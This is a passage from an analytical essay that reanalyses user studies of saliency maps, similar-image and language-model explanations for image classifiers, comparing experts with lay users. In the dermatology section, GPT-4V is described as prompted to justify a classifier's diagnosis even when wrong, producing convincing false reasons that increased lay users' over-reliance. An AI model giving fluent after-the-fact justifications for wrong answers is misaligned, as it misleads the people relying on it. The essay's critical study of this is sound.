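In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. Each participant did two tasks involving networks meant to detect buses and trains.

The first task was model selection. Im and colleagues trained one model on correctly labelled pictures and the other on a set in which every picture labelled "bus or train" really showed a car, van or truck, so the second model was in effect a car detector. Participants studied 32 example pictures with both models' answers and confidence scores, then answered 15 questions. In three, they chose which model a company should install at a station, depending on whether the company cared more about false alarms or missed vehicles. In each of the other 12, they saw a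 new picture without the models' answers and chose which model was more likely to get it right.

The second task, counterfactual simulation, used only the correctly trained network. Participants saw a picture, the network's answer, and a copy of the picture with a blurred rectangle covering 60% of its width and 60% of its height. They had to say whether the blur would change the network's answer. They answered 12 such questions, again after 32 examples.

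One group saw no explanations. The other six saw Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a specially made "oracle" map, either with the examples only or with both the examples and the questions. SmoothGrad adds random noise to a picture many times, works out how strongly the class score depends on each pixel, and averages the results:

$$M(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x F(x+n_i)$$

Here $F$ is the class score and $n_i$ is the noise added to the $i$-th copy. The map has a value for every pixel, so it is much finer than Grad-CAM's grid.

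Some groups saw maps only with the examples, because a map on a test question can reveal the model's answer. For these groups, the maps could help only through what people had learned about the model earlier.

The paper's appendix prints the participants' written comments, and counting them gives the group sizes:

| Maps | People | Model selection | p | Counterfactual simulation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
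| None | 6 | 67.8% | | 56.9% | |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 5 | 80.0% | 0.074 | 65.3% | 0.459 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 7 | 68.6% | 0.906 | 63.1% | 0.438 |
| Oracle, examples only | 6 | 72.2% | 0.518 | 54.2% | 0.740 |
| SmoothGrad throughout | 6 | 48.9% | 0.010 | 63.3% | 0.398 |
| Grad-CAM throughout | 6 | 66.7% | 0.875 | 58.3% | 0.867 |
| Oracle throughout | 6 | 75.6% | 0.249 | 68.1% | 0.171 |

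Each p-value compares a group with the one that saw no maps. Because there were six comparisons per task, Im and colleagues lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.05/6, or 0.0083. None of the results passed. (The two SmoothGrad figures for counterfactual simulation are probably slightly misprinted, since no number of correct answers from five or six people produces them. The p-values fit 63.3% and 63.9% better.)

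This is weak evidence that maps don't help. The p-values and published confidence intervals treat every answer as independent, as if the 90 answers from six people had come from 90 people. Even if the answers were independent, a group would have had to beat the baseline by about 17 points in model selection, or 20 in counterfactual simulation, to be significantly better. Similar images gave lay users a benefit of 3.6 points on ImageNet, an effect that would have been too small to detect here.

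In the result closest to significance, people who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout the model-selection task scored 18.9 points below those who saw none. They also scored 31.1 points below those who saw the same kind of map only with the examples. Im and colleagues didn't test this second gap. It is the largest of 21 possible pairwise differences, so chance probably exaggerates it, but it is hard to attribute entirely to chance. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap would still be more than three standard errors.

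The written comments suggest how the maps could have hurt performance. One person in the SmoothGrad group thought that many highlighted pixels meant the model was confused. Another thought that a model highlighting more points was the safer choice for catching every train. Across all the map types, 7 of the 18 people who saw maps only with the examples mentioned comparing a new picture with similar examples, compared with 1 of the 18 who saw maps throughout. People who had a map for the new picture may have relied on it instead of remembering how the models had behaved. But Grad-CAM users scored about the same either way, so this can't fully explain the effect.

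### A map that contains the answer

People may do badly with an ordinary saliency map either because it lacks the information they need or because they fail to see it. Im and colleagues built the oracle map to separate these two possibilities. They drew it by rule, using what they already knew about the models' answers.

For model selection, the rules were:

1. If a model detects a bus or train, highlight a vehicle, or any rectangular region if the picture has no vehicle.
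2. If it doesn't, highlight some other object.
3. If both models give the same answer, highlight the same object in both maps, but more brightly for the more confident model.

For a picture of a parked car beside a tree, the car detector's map highlights the car, which means the detector wrongly predicted "bus or train". The other model's map highlights the tree, which means that model correctly predicted "no bus or train". Anyone who has worked out these rules can answer all 12 picture questions correctly without knowing anything about neural networks.

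The group that saw oracle maps throughout scored 75.6%. That is a benefit of 7.8 points, but it is weak evidence because the comparison is as imprecise as the others. The score itself is more informative, because it is below the 80% that someone would have scored by using the rules on every picture and getting all three station questions wrong. One participant came close to the real rule and bet against the first model whenever it highlighted a car. Another concluded that the models differed in how they used smooth lines and odd shapes.

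So people with machine-learning experience can miss an answer that a map shows them. This suggests that making the other heatmaps more faithful to the network may not make them more useful either. But nobody had told these participants how the oracle map worked. The researchers in the 2021 label-checking study each knew their explanation method well, and they would presumably have done better if given the rules. Giving one group the rules before starting would have shown how much of the problem was unfamiliarity.

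In counterfactual simulation, the oracle highlighted the vehicle when the model had detected one and random places when it hadn't. The random highlights were a hint that no single place mattered, so blurring couldn't change the model's answer from "absent" to "present". Participants could also have learned this from the examples, in which blurring never caused that change. Five of the six participants without maps mentioned the pattern, compared with 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 4 of the 12 with the oracle.

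The difference between the no-map group and the users of ordinary maps is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002 by an exact test on those counts). It is some of the better evidence in the study because it counts people rather than answers, though it depends on how the researchers interpreted free-text comments. Maps seem to have drawn attention away from a simple regularity in the model's behaviour. Surprisingly, noticing this regularity didn't give the no-map group a high score. The opposite happened in model selection. There, 5 of 12 oracle users mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses, compared with 1 of 6 people without maps, but the oracle users' decisions were not clearly better.

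A larger experiment did find a benefit, on a task much like counterfactual simulation. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new pictures. Each picture came with 12 similar examples and the network's results on them, and half the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples. Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045).

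That is less than one extra correct prediction per person, and both groups did poorly. The network had reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants had particular trouble foreseeing errors. They expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%. The maps did change what people noticed. Features that a map can highlight, such as legs and ears, made up 84% of the features they named with maps and 55% without. Properties such as lighting or contrast can also affect a network, but a heatmap cannot mark them.

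### Eighteen practitioners looking for bugs

Developers usually choose what to look at, form a suspicion and check it, rather than answering fixed questions about fixed pictures. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?*, gave 18 practitioners an hour to work this way on a ten-species bird classifier that an intern had supposedly left behind.

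The researchers planted the bugs by selecting the training pictures. Every gila woodpecker in the training set appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. The pine grosbeaks were all red males, so the classifier tended to mistake the yellow females for goldfinches. Participants could move freely between SmoothGrad maps, written lists of the features the model seemed to use, a table of which species it confused, and a page of facts about the birds.

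Two-thirds of the practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study found bugs. The researchers gave one point for a bug with a sensible fix and half a point for a bug alone, and the average score was 3.5. They prompted some of this success by discussing four particular failures with participants after letting them explore. The success also can't be attributed to the maps alone, because everyone had the other tools and nobody worked without explanations.

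Six participants had built at most one computer vision model, five had less than four years' experience, and seven had more. Experienced participants generally found more bugs. The inexperienced ones who found at most one bug didn't know where to start or what a fix might look like. Inexperienced participants also dismissed rare errors, whereas some experienced ones pointed out that an error might be rare only because of the mix of test pictures. When a model misclassified a single goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker, only two participants, both highly experienced, suggested a plausible cause.

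Three of the seven most experienced people found fewer than two bugs, and Balayn and colleagues left them out of their plots by experience. They explain that these three didn't want to look for bugs by examining the model's features. That is a fair description of the mismatch between these people and the method, but the mismatch is also a result about experts, and leaving it out makes experience look more helpful than it was.

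Experienced people also relied more on the saliency maps, which they already knew, and were slower to try the written explanations. Less experienced people switched between the two more easily. This resembles the behavior of the data scientists who trusted SHAP because it was popular. Only two of the 18 practitioners asked how the maps were computed, and none considered that some highlighted pixels might be noise.

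Several mistakes came from how people used the maps. Some assumed that any feature the map highlighted must be good if the picture was correctly labelled and bad if it was wrongly labelled. With the woodpeckers, this would lead them to approve of the cactus. One person decided after a few pictures that the model relied too much on colour for most species. They then found pictures of other species that seemed to confirm this and stopped, without working out which colours or species were the problem. This is confirmation bias, and a heatmap that only marks the bird does little to correct it.

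Most participants also overlooked bugs in which the classifier identified a species correctly for a bad reason, until the researchers prompted them. They started from the table of confusions, which doesn't reveal such bugs. A saliency map should be most useful for finding them, but only if someone thinks to open it.

Technical knowledge helped more with some bugs than with others. Anyone can see when a map highlights a cactus instead of the bird, although even then it is debatable whether this is a bug, because gila woodpeckers live among cacti. When the map highlights the bird itself, a developer has to know which markings distinguish the species. Participants said they had trouble interpreting such maps because they didn't know birds, and turned to the written features and the fact page for help. Two who had understood how the woodpeckers differ didn't look up the grosbeaks, and so missed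 the clue that males and females have different colours.

### Which bugs people caught from the maps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people recruited through a university mailing list played the role of quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning, and the researchers checked their knowledge with a few questions. The testers saw pictures, the classifier's labels and saliency maps, then rated how ready the model was to sell on a scale from 1 to 5.

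One version of the model was sound and the others were faulty. One faulty version had random weights in its last layer, another was trained on randomly labelled pictures, and a third was tested on dog breeds missing from its training data. The testers firmly rejected all of these, mostly because the predicted labels were wrong, and rarely mentioned the maps. This was sensible, because an error like calling a pug a Great Pyrenees is enough to show that a classifier isn't ready, even without a heatmap.

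The remaining fault was different. The training pictures showed every breed against its own background, such as beagles in a canyon and chihuahuas against a blue sky, and the test pictures used the same backgrounds. The labels would therefore have looked fine, and the maps were the main clue. These are the average ratings for each kind of map:

| Map | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
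|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The gradient map is SmoothGrad without the noise, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the picture fades in from black. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people rated the faulty model more than 1.5 points lower than the sound one, and most explained that the map didn't highlight what they had expected. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one.

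Adebayo and colleagues rightly stress that the testers didn't reject this model as firmly as the others, and that some still recommended it, but this emphasis understates how much the maps helped. The odd backgrounds were visible whichever map people saw, so if the pictures alone had made them suspicious, ratings should have dropped with Integrated Gradients too. The drop with the other two probably came from the maps. The size of the benefit is unknown because nobody rated the models without a map.

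The follow-up did include such a control. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on an irrelevant signal added to the pictures. The signals in the wider study were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The researchers warned half of the participants' two groups, chosen at random, that a model might rely on something irrelevant, and told the other group nothing. Some ratings came with SmoothGrad maps, some with TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names, and some with the training images that had most influenced the prediction. These were the median ratings:

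| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that only TCAV led people to reject a faulty model, and only after a warning. SmoothGrad seems slightly more beneficial than that conclusion suggests. People without an explanation gave the faulty model a 4, and SmoothGrad lowered this to a 3 while leaving the sound model at 4. But a 3 is still noncommittal, which isn't much use to a company that has to decide whether to use the model. People who saw training images gave both models lukewarm ratings. The images didn't help them tell the sound model from the faulty one, though similar images may help someone check a single label.

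The warning supplied one thing that experts bring to debugging, an idea of what might be wrong, but it didn't change the median rating of the faulty model with SmoothGrad. Measurements of the maps suggest why. Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of tagged dog pictures with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The maps scored 0.76 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.73 for one that didn't. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether the model relied on it, however much they knew about machine learning.

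For the blurred background, the score was only 0.30 even when the model relied on it. A map can't highlight a tag in a picture that doesn't have one, so a developer also has to pick the right picture to look at. Experience should help here, since someone who has seen a network rely on hospital tags in X-rays will know to check for them. In these experiments, however, the researchers chose the pictures.

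### The missing comparison with lay users

None of these studies reports all four groups needed for an expertise effect (experts and lay users, each with and without an explanation):

| Study | Participants | Group without explanations | Lay group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im and colleagues | 42 with some machine-learning experience | Yes | No |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | 64 with a technical background | Yes | No |
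| Balayn and colleagues | 18 practitioners | No | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues (2020) | 54, mostly with machine-learning experience | No | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues (2022) | 200, from novices to researchers | Yes | Not reported separately |

Some of these participants were also not clearly experts. Im and colleagues required only some experience, and one participant wrote that they didn't know much about the subject. Alqaraawi and colleagues didn't control for machine-learning knowledge, and suggested repeating their study with experts or lay users.

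The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues came closest to comparing experts with lay users directly. Its participants included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field, but the published ratings combine all participants. Splitting the ratings by background would show whether SmoothGrad lowered the researchers' ratings of faulty models more than the novices'. The groups would be small, and the ratings don't measure whether participants made correct decisions, but the analysis would directly compare experts and novices on a task where experts ought to have an advantage.

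Adding lay users to Im and colleagues' model-selection task would give a clearer answer but require many more participants. With 15 questions per person, chance variation would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in how much experts and lay users benefit, researchers would need at least 180 people in each of the four groups, including at least 360 experts overall. Asking each person more questions would reduce the number of people needed.

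## When the expertise is in the images and not in the model

Unlike the debugging studies, a much larger study of medical images tested both experts and lay users. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the same four kinds of AI help to 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. The experts were the physicians, who know what diseases look like but don't necessarily know how a classifier works. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The detailed figures come from the December 2025 preprint.

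### Two groups, two tasks

Each lay person judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole), and the classifier was right on ten of them. The physicians had the harder job of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a lymphoma of the skin. Their classifier was right about 79% of the time.

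Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four displays. The confidence-only display showed just the classifier's prediction and its confidence. The other three each added a Grad-CAM map, three similar images with the predicted label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. In half of the design, people answered alone and then again with the AI's help, while in the other half they saw the AI's suggestion from the start.

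GPT-4V was given the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis and told to justify that diagnosis, so its written explanations did not describe how the classifier had reached its prediction. If the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V gave reasons for the wrong answer. In one case the classifier took an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. That is a real warning sign for melanoma, and a lay person who had just read a tutorial on such signs would probably find it convincing.

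Each task resembles something its group might really do. A lay person might photograph a mole and ask an app about it, while a physician might have to work out what a patient's photograph shows. Few lay people could name a skin lymphoma, and we would learn little about how physicians diagnose by having them choose between two answers. But because the tasks differ, the study can't measure an expertise effect. The two groups judged different diseases with the help of different classifiers, and even the instructions to GPT-4V differed, with one version for lay readers and another for medical readers. Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

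### What each explanation added for lay people

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI. The gains for each display include the effect of seeing the prediction, so the last column subtracts the prediction-only gain:

| Display | Gain over unaided accuracy | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Benefit of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
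| Prediction only | 4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | |
| Grad-CAM | 5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | 0.7 |
| Similar images | 6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | 1.5 |
| Language model | 7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | 2.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the prediction. Grad-CAM added 0.7 points (95% interval −3.0 to 4.4), close to the 0.1 points that lay users gained from it on the mixed ImageNet photographs. The language model added 2.9 points, which is also compatible with no benefit (p = 0.102).

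The columns for right and wrong advice are more informative. There were only two possible answers, so if accuracy rose when the AI was right or fell when it was wrong, people were agreeing with it more. Compared with the prediction alone, the language model's explanation raised agreement by 4.8 points when the AI was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither increase is significant on its own, but the two combined are (p = 0.032). So the explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

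The d′ measure shows whether people also got better at telling good advice from bad. If their unaided accuracy was the same 69.7% on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, d′ is between 0.91 and 0.93 for all four displays. If their unaided accuracy was lower on the photographs the AI got wrong, all four values are lower but still almost equal. The explanations seem to have changed how much people trusted the AI without helping them judge when to trust it.

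Trusting the AI more still helped in this experiment, because the AI was right five times out of six. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate classifier, the language model's explanations would help more than the prediction alone as long as the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. For patients, though, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. The AI raised accuracy by 11 points on harmless moles but only half a point on melanomas, so it mainly prevented false alarms.

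Lay people also didn't seem to notice when an explanation was poor. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people shown text improved about 9 points more than those shown similar images, and at least 11 points more than those shown Grad-CAM. A vague sentence about irregular borders reads much like a good one, so it is harder to spot than a bad heatmap, which looks odd, as the salient-object maps did to people judging dogs.

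### Physicians and the prediction alone

Without the AI, the physicians' first-listed diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. The photographs were hard to diagnose. Half showed dark skin, and Xu and colleagues had picked the four main diseases because earlier research found that doctors diagnose them less accurately on dark skin. The physicians also had no patient history and couldn't examine the patients.

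The AI's help raised both scores a lot. These are the gains in percentage points, after adjustment for differences between participants:

| Display | First diagnosis right | Compared with prediction only | Any of three right | Compared with prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 25.8 | | 45.0 | |
| Grad-CAM | 21.6 | −4.2 | 48.8 | +3.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | −4.8 | 43.8 | −1.2 |
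| Language model | 17.7 | −8.1 | 36.9 | −8.1 |

According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the published study, clinicians did best with only a prediction. In the preprint, this holds for the first-listed diagnosis, but Grad-CAM users gained most when a match with any of the three diagnoses counted as correct. Even on the first diagnosis, the prediction's advantage over the language model is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 21 points and a p-value above 0.2. Physicians may have gained less from explanations than from the prediction alone, or the explanations may have made no difference.

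The physicians' and lay people's benefits are hard to compare because the two groups had different starting points, diseases and instructions. Physicians started at 11.5% and could gain nearly 90 points, while lay people started at 70% and could gain 30, so an eight-point difference between two displays means something different for each group. For the language model, subtracting the lay benefit from the physicians' gives −8.1 minus 2.9, or −11 points, but that gap can't be attributed to expertise alone.

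The written explanations may also have helped physicians judge when they were right. Without the AI, physicians' confidence barely correlated with whether they were right (0.08). With the language model, the correlation was 0.49, a significant difference. This could be useful even without a gain in accuracy, because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order a biopsy or refer the patient.

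### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

The study claims that physicians were hardly affected when the AI was wrong, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall. The physicians' accuracy changed by 0 to 2.1 points, depending on the display, and none of the changes was significant. Lay people's accuracy fell by 15 to 21 points.

But the physicians had little accuracy to lose. If they got 11.5% of these photographs right on their own, they could lose at most 11.5 percentage points, which is less than lay people lost with the prediction alone. Their accuracy may have been even lower on the photographs that the AI got wrong.

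Accuracy scores on the open-ended task also leave out most of the harm that bad advice can do. A lay person who gives up the right answer for the AI's wrong one becomes less accurate. But a physician who first writes "psoriasis", then switches to the AI's "Lyme disease" when the patient has eczema, was wrong both times, so following the bad advice doesn't change the score.

By a rough calculation, physicians would have lost only about 3.5 points from wrong advice if they had accepted it as readily as right advice. Their first diagnosis improved by 21.5 points on average. If all of this came from the four-fifths of cases where the AI was right, the gain in those cases was about 27 points out of a possible 88.5. So physicians adopted correct advice that they hadn't thought of about 30% of the time, compared with about 35% for lay people by the same calculation. Applying the 30% rate to wrong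 advice gives the loss of about 3.5 points.

The experiment was too small to detect a loss of that size. If the groups were of equal size, about 77 physicians answered first and then saw the AI, and each saw two or three wrong suggestions. That makes about 190 decisions, and physicians would have got around 22 of them right on their own. A loss of 3.5 points means changing about seven of those correct answers to wrong ones, or fewer than two for each kind of display. The comparison between displays is just as imprecise. When the AI was wrong, physicians with the language model did 2.8 points better than those with the prediction alone, but the interval runs from −9 to 15 points.

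None of this shows that physicians were misled. They may well have rejected bad suggestions because the rash didn't look like the suggested disease. In Zewe's article, Xu explains the result by saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. But these physicians' initial diagnoses were wrong nearly nine times out of ten, so they can't have been a reliable check. A better test would count how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever they had written before.

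The physicians' independence also lowered their accuracy. They would have scored about 79% by copying the AI every time, but with its help their first diagnosis was right only about 33% of the time. Their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, which suggests that they often wrote the AI's answer below their own. Lay people came much closer to their AI's accuracy, with 76% against its 83%, so by this standard they made better use of good advice than the physicians did.

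Their caution was more reasonable than these scores suggest. Xu and colleagues had selected photographs that the classifier did well on. In ordinary testing it averaged only 48% on the four main diseases, about what a physician with some experience of such tools might have expected. Experts may also lose faith in a system quickly. Ford and Keane describe a study by Nourani, King and Ragan in which domain experts who saw a classifier's errors first trusted it less than experts who saw its successes first. The order made no such difference to novices, who overestimated the classifier's accuracy even after several errors. An expert who catches one early mistake might reject good advice for the rest of the session.

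### What the medical students add

The 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, which allows a fairer comparison between levels of medical knowledge. Xu and colleagues report that students followed the AI more closely than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Their main statistical evidence is the share of "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, this share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (p = 0.005).

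This measure has a serious flaw, because people can meet the definition without deferring to anyone. Take a physician who ignores the AI and gets 11.5% of cases right. With 2.5 cases on which the AI is wrong, the chance of getting all of them wrong is

$$(1-0.115)^{2.5}\approx 0.74$$

About three-quarters of physicians would appear to defer to the AI even if they never read its advice, provided they got something else right. A lay person with 70% accuracy who ignored the AI would get both such cases wrong only 9% of the time.

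The same problem affects the comparison with students. If the students' unaided accuracy was 8%, the formula gives 81%, 7 points above the physicians' figure. A small difference in diagnostic skill could therefore produce the whole gap, even if both groups treated the AI the same way. Differences in skill also explain part of another finding, that deferential people did worse on their own (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people). People who know less are more likely to miss the cases that the AI misses.

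The students' results fit the idea that medical knowledge protects against bad advice, but they don't establish it. They also suggest that reasoning ability, which is neither medical nor technical expertise, matters. The deferential share fell by 4.4 points for each extra question people answered correctly on a three-question reasoning test, so the difference between no correct answers and three would be about 13 points, twice the difference between students and physicians.

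Seeing the AI's advice first might weaken any protection physicians have against deferring to it. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weakness in that protection, but the preprint's supplement reports no significant difference between the two orders for physicians. Their final accuracy was about the same either way.

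### Specialists who did gain from explanations

Dermatologists know far more about skin than generalist physicians do, and one study found that explanations helped them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI prediction alone and with a prediction plus an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching melanomas and clearing harmless moles, was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation added (p = 0.013).

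That is a benefit of 2.8 points, almost the same as the 2.9 points lay people got from the language model. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. There was no lay group, so we still can't calculate an expertise effect. But the result contradicts a simple rule that people who know the subject are better off without explanations.

The difference between the dermatologists and the primary care physicians could come from the explanations. The explanations given to the dermatologists were meant to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning, so the dermatologists could presumably check each claim against the picture. A primary care physician who has rarely seen a skin lymphoma can't easily check a list of its supposed signs. This fits Chen and colleagues' point that explanations help only people with some intuition about the task.

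### Known objects, dog breeds and unfamiliar digits

Knowledge of the subject also varies among lay users. Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy separately for the ImageNet classes that participants said they knew and those they didn't, so we can calculate the benefit of each explanation for both:

| Condition | Known classes | Unknown classes | Benefit, known | Benefit, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
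| Confidence only | 73.07% | 69.89% | | |
| Grad-CAM | 72.69% | 72.22% | −0.4 | +2.3 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 74.11% | 73.01% | +1.0 | +3.1 |
| Salient-object map | 73.37% | 66.99% | +0.3 | −2.9 |
| 3-NN | 76.46% | 74.32% | +3.4 | +4.4 |

The two classifier heatmaps and 3-NN helped slightly more with unknown classes, as we would expect if people who know the subject need less help. The salient-object map, which doesn't depend on the classifier, shows the opposite pattern. But people said they didn't know the class in only about a fifth of the trials, and the difference in Grad-CAM's benefit (2.7 points) has a standard error of about 5 points, even if every decision was independent. The table shows only that a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

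For dog images, knowing the breed made practically no difference. People who saw only the confidence score were right 61.88% of the time when they said they knew the breed and 61.59% when they said they didn't. Similar images lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on known breeds and 3.8 points on unknown ones. A yes-or-no question about familiarity is a weak measure of expertise, because people who say they know what a malamute is may not be able to tell one from an Eskimo dog, and they may know the predicted breed but not the true one.

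Ford and Keane's 2022 digit experiment gives much clearer evidence, because each participant was in effect an expert on ordinary numerals and a novice on Kannada digits. Each participant brought the same machine-learning knowledge, patience and eyesight to both sets. Ford and Keane also matched the sets for visual similarity and showed participants an average image of every digit before they began.

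When people gave a definite answer, they accepted nearly all of the right labels on ordinary numerals and 90% on Kannada digits. The share of wrong labels they caught also fell, from 77% to 43%. Together these changes lower d′ from about 3.4 to 1.1, so unfamiliarity made people much worse at telling right labels from wrong ones and didn't just change how readily they said yes. They spent about 15.4 seconds on wrong labels in both scripts, so they weren't simply rushing.

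The similar images on the screen didn't make up for the missing knowledge. To see that a digit has the wrong shape, a person has to know how much its shape can vary before it becomes a different digit. People know, for example, that a handwritten 2 may have a loop at the bottom. But three neighbours chosen because they resemble a mislabelled Kannada digit can make the mistake look like normal variation.

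Similar images, shown as explanations, can make a mistake look more acceptable even to people who know the subject thoroughly. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues that used ordinary numerals. People who saw similar images rated wrong labels as less wrong than people given no explanation did, though they still recognised them as errors.

The typical images in Ford and Keane's 2025 experiment seem to have supplied some of that knowledge, since people judged more labels correctly with them. But people didn't seem to notice the improvement, since their helpfulness ratings and their trust in the system didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of images. The experiment had no familiar digits, so we don't know whether people who could already read the script would have gained as much. They probably wouldn't have, because they would already know what the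 digits should look like.

### From physicians to machine-learning experts

Familiarity with the pictures made a large difference to how many wrong digits people caught, but machine-learning expertise had no clear effect on accuracy on ImageNet. Because these results come from different tasks and measure accuracy rather than benefit, we can't use them to determine which kind of knowledge makes explanations more useful. They do suggest that the first thing to ask when predicting how well people will check labels is what they know about the images.

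A machine-learning researcher looking at skin photographs is more like the lay people in Xu's study than like the physicians. Nearly everyone can recognize ladles and spiders, so a researcher's training is more likely to make a difference with photographs of those.

Medical training and machine-learning training may protect people from a bad explanation in different ways. A dermatologist who reads that a mole is asymmetrical can look at the mole and disagree. A machine-learning researcher may be unable to judge the mole but can ask how the explanation was produced. In Xu's study, the language model was given the diagnosis and prompted to defend it, so its fluent reasons were almost no evidence that the diagnosis was right. Someone who knows this should find the explanation less convincing, even without medical knowledge.

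If so, machine-learning expertise might matter more for written explanations than for heatmaps. Grad-CAM raised lay people's agreement with the AI by less than a point, so there was little over-reliance for an expert to avoid. The language model's explanations influenced them much more. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how much their participants knew about machine learning, so their results can't test this idea. A simple experiment could test it by telling half of a lay group how GPT-4V's explanations were produced and checking whether they still followed the wrong ones.

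## Whether lay-user results can stand in for expert results

Far more lay people than machine-learning experts have taken part in tests of saliency maps, so it is tempting to reuse the lay results when the question is about experts. That takes four premises:

1. An explanation carries the same information for everyone who sees it.
2. Experts extract no more from it than lay users do.
3. Both groups face the same task.
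4. The people tested represent their groups.

The conclusion is that experts benefit about as much as lay users, or $\Delta(e)\approx 0$.

### Same map, different readers

The first premise is hard to dispute if taken literally, since Grad-CAM draws the same heatmap for every viewer. Guo and colleagues measure the information in an explanation by how much better an ideal reasoner would do with the explanation alone than with only the base rates. This measure depends on the explanation and the task, not on any real person. In their chest X-ray example, similar cases were worth more by this measure than SHAP or LIME, another method that scores parts of the input by importance. All of them were worth much less than the patient's full data, so even with the best explanation, the reader still had to do most of the interpretation.

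One can object that a signal is only informative to someone who knows how it arises. Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner knows how often each kind of explanation accompanies a wrong label. No real person knows this, but an expert does know that a saliency map highlighting the bird is weak evidence that the label is correct. The reply is that the readers differ here, not the explanations, which preserves the premise but leaves the whole difficulty for the next one.

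The claim that experts get no more from explanations than lay users do is much less safe. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation, so any benefit comes from what people miss without it. Suppose the best attainable accuracy on some task is 90%, and that lay users reach 72% unaided and experts 80%. A heatmap that closes a sixth of each group's gap to 90% would add 3 points for lay users and about 1.7 for experts. There is no particular reason to expect equal benefits if the two groups miss different amounts or different things.

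*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* describes how people who know the subject matter rely less on explanations of single predictions, because they can often decide from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall.

Müller defends the premise that lay-user results can stand in for expert results by arguing that if a task requires knowing what the network found, and the saliency map shows only where it found it, even experts can't supply the missing information. This seems right for an image of a bee-eater that the network labelled "lorikeet".

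But Müller also suggests that experts may be better at getting from "where" to "what", based on a study of radiologists. Those with more expertise benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones, while for those with less expertise, the colour scheme mattered instead. A radiologist can recognise a fracture in a highlighted spot on a bone, but a machine-learning researcher who doesn't know birds can't interpret a highlighted wing in the same way. So the premise is plausible for checking bird labels, but less so for tasks where knowing how networks fail helps people interpret the highlighted area.

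### The same task

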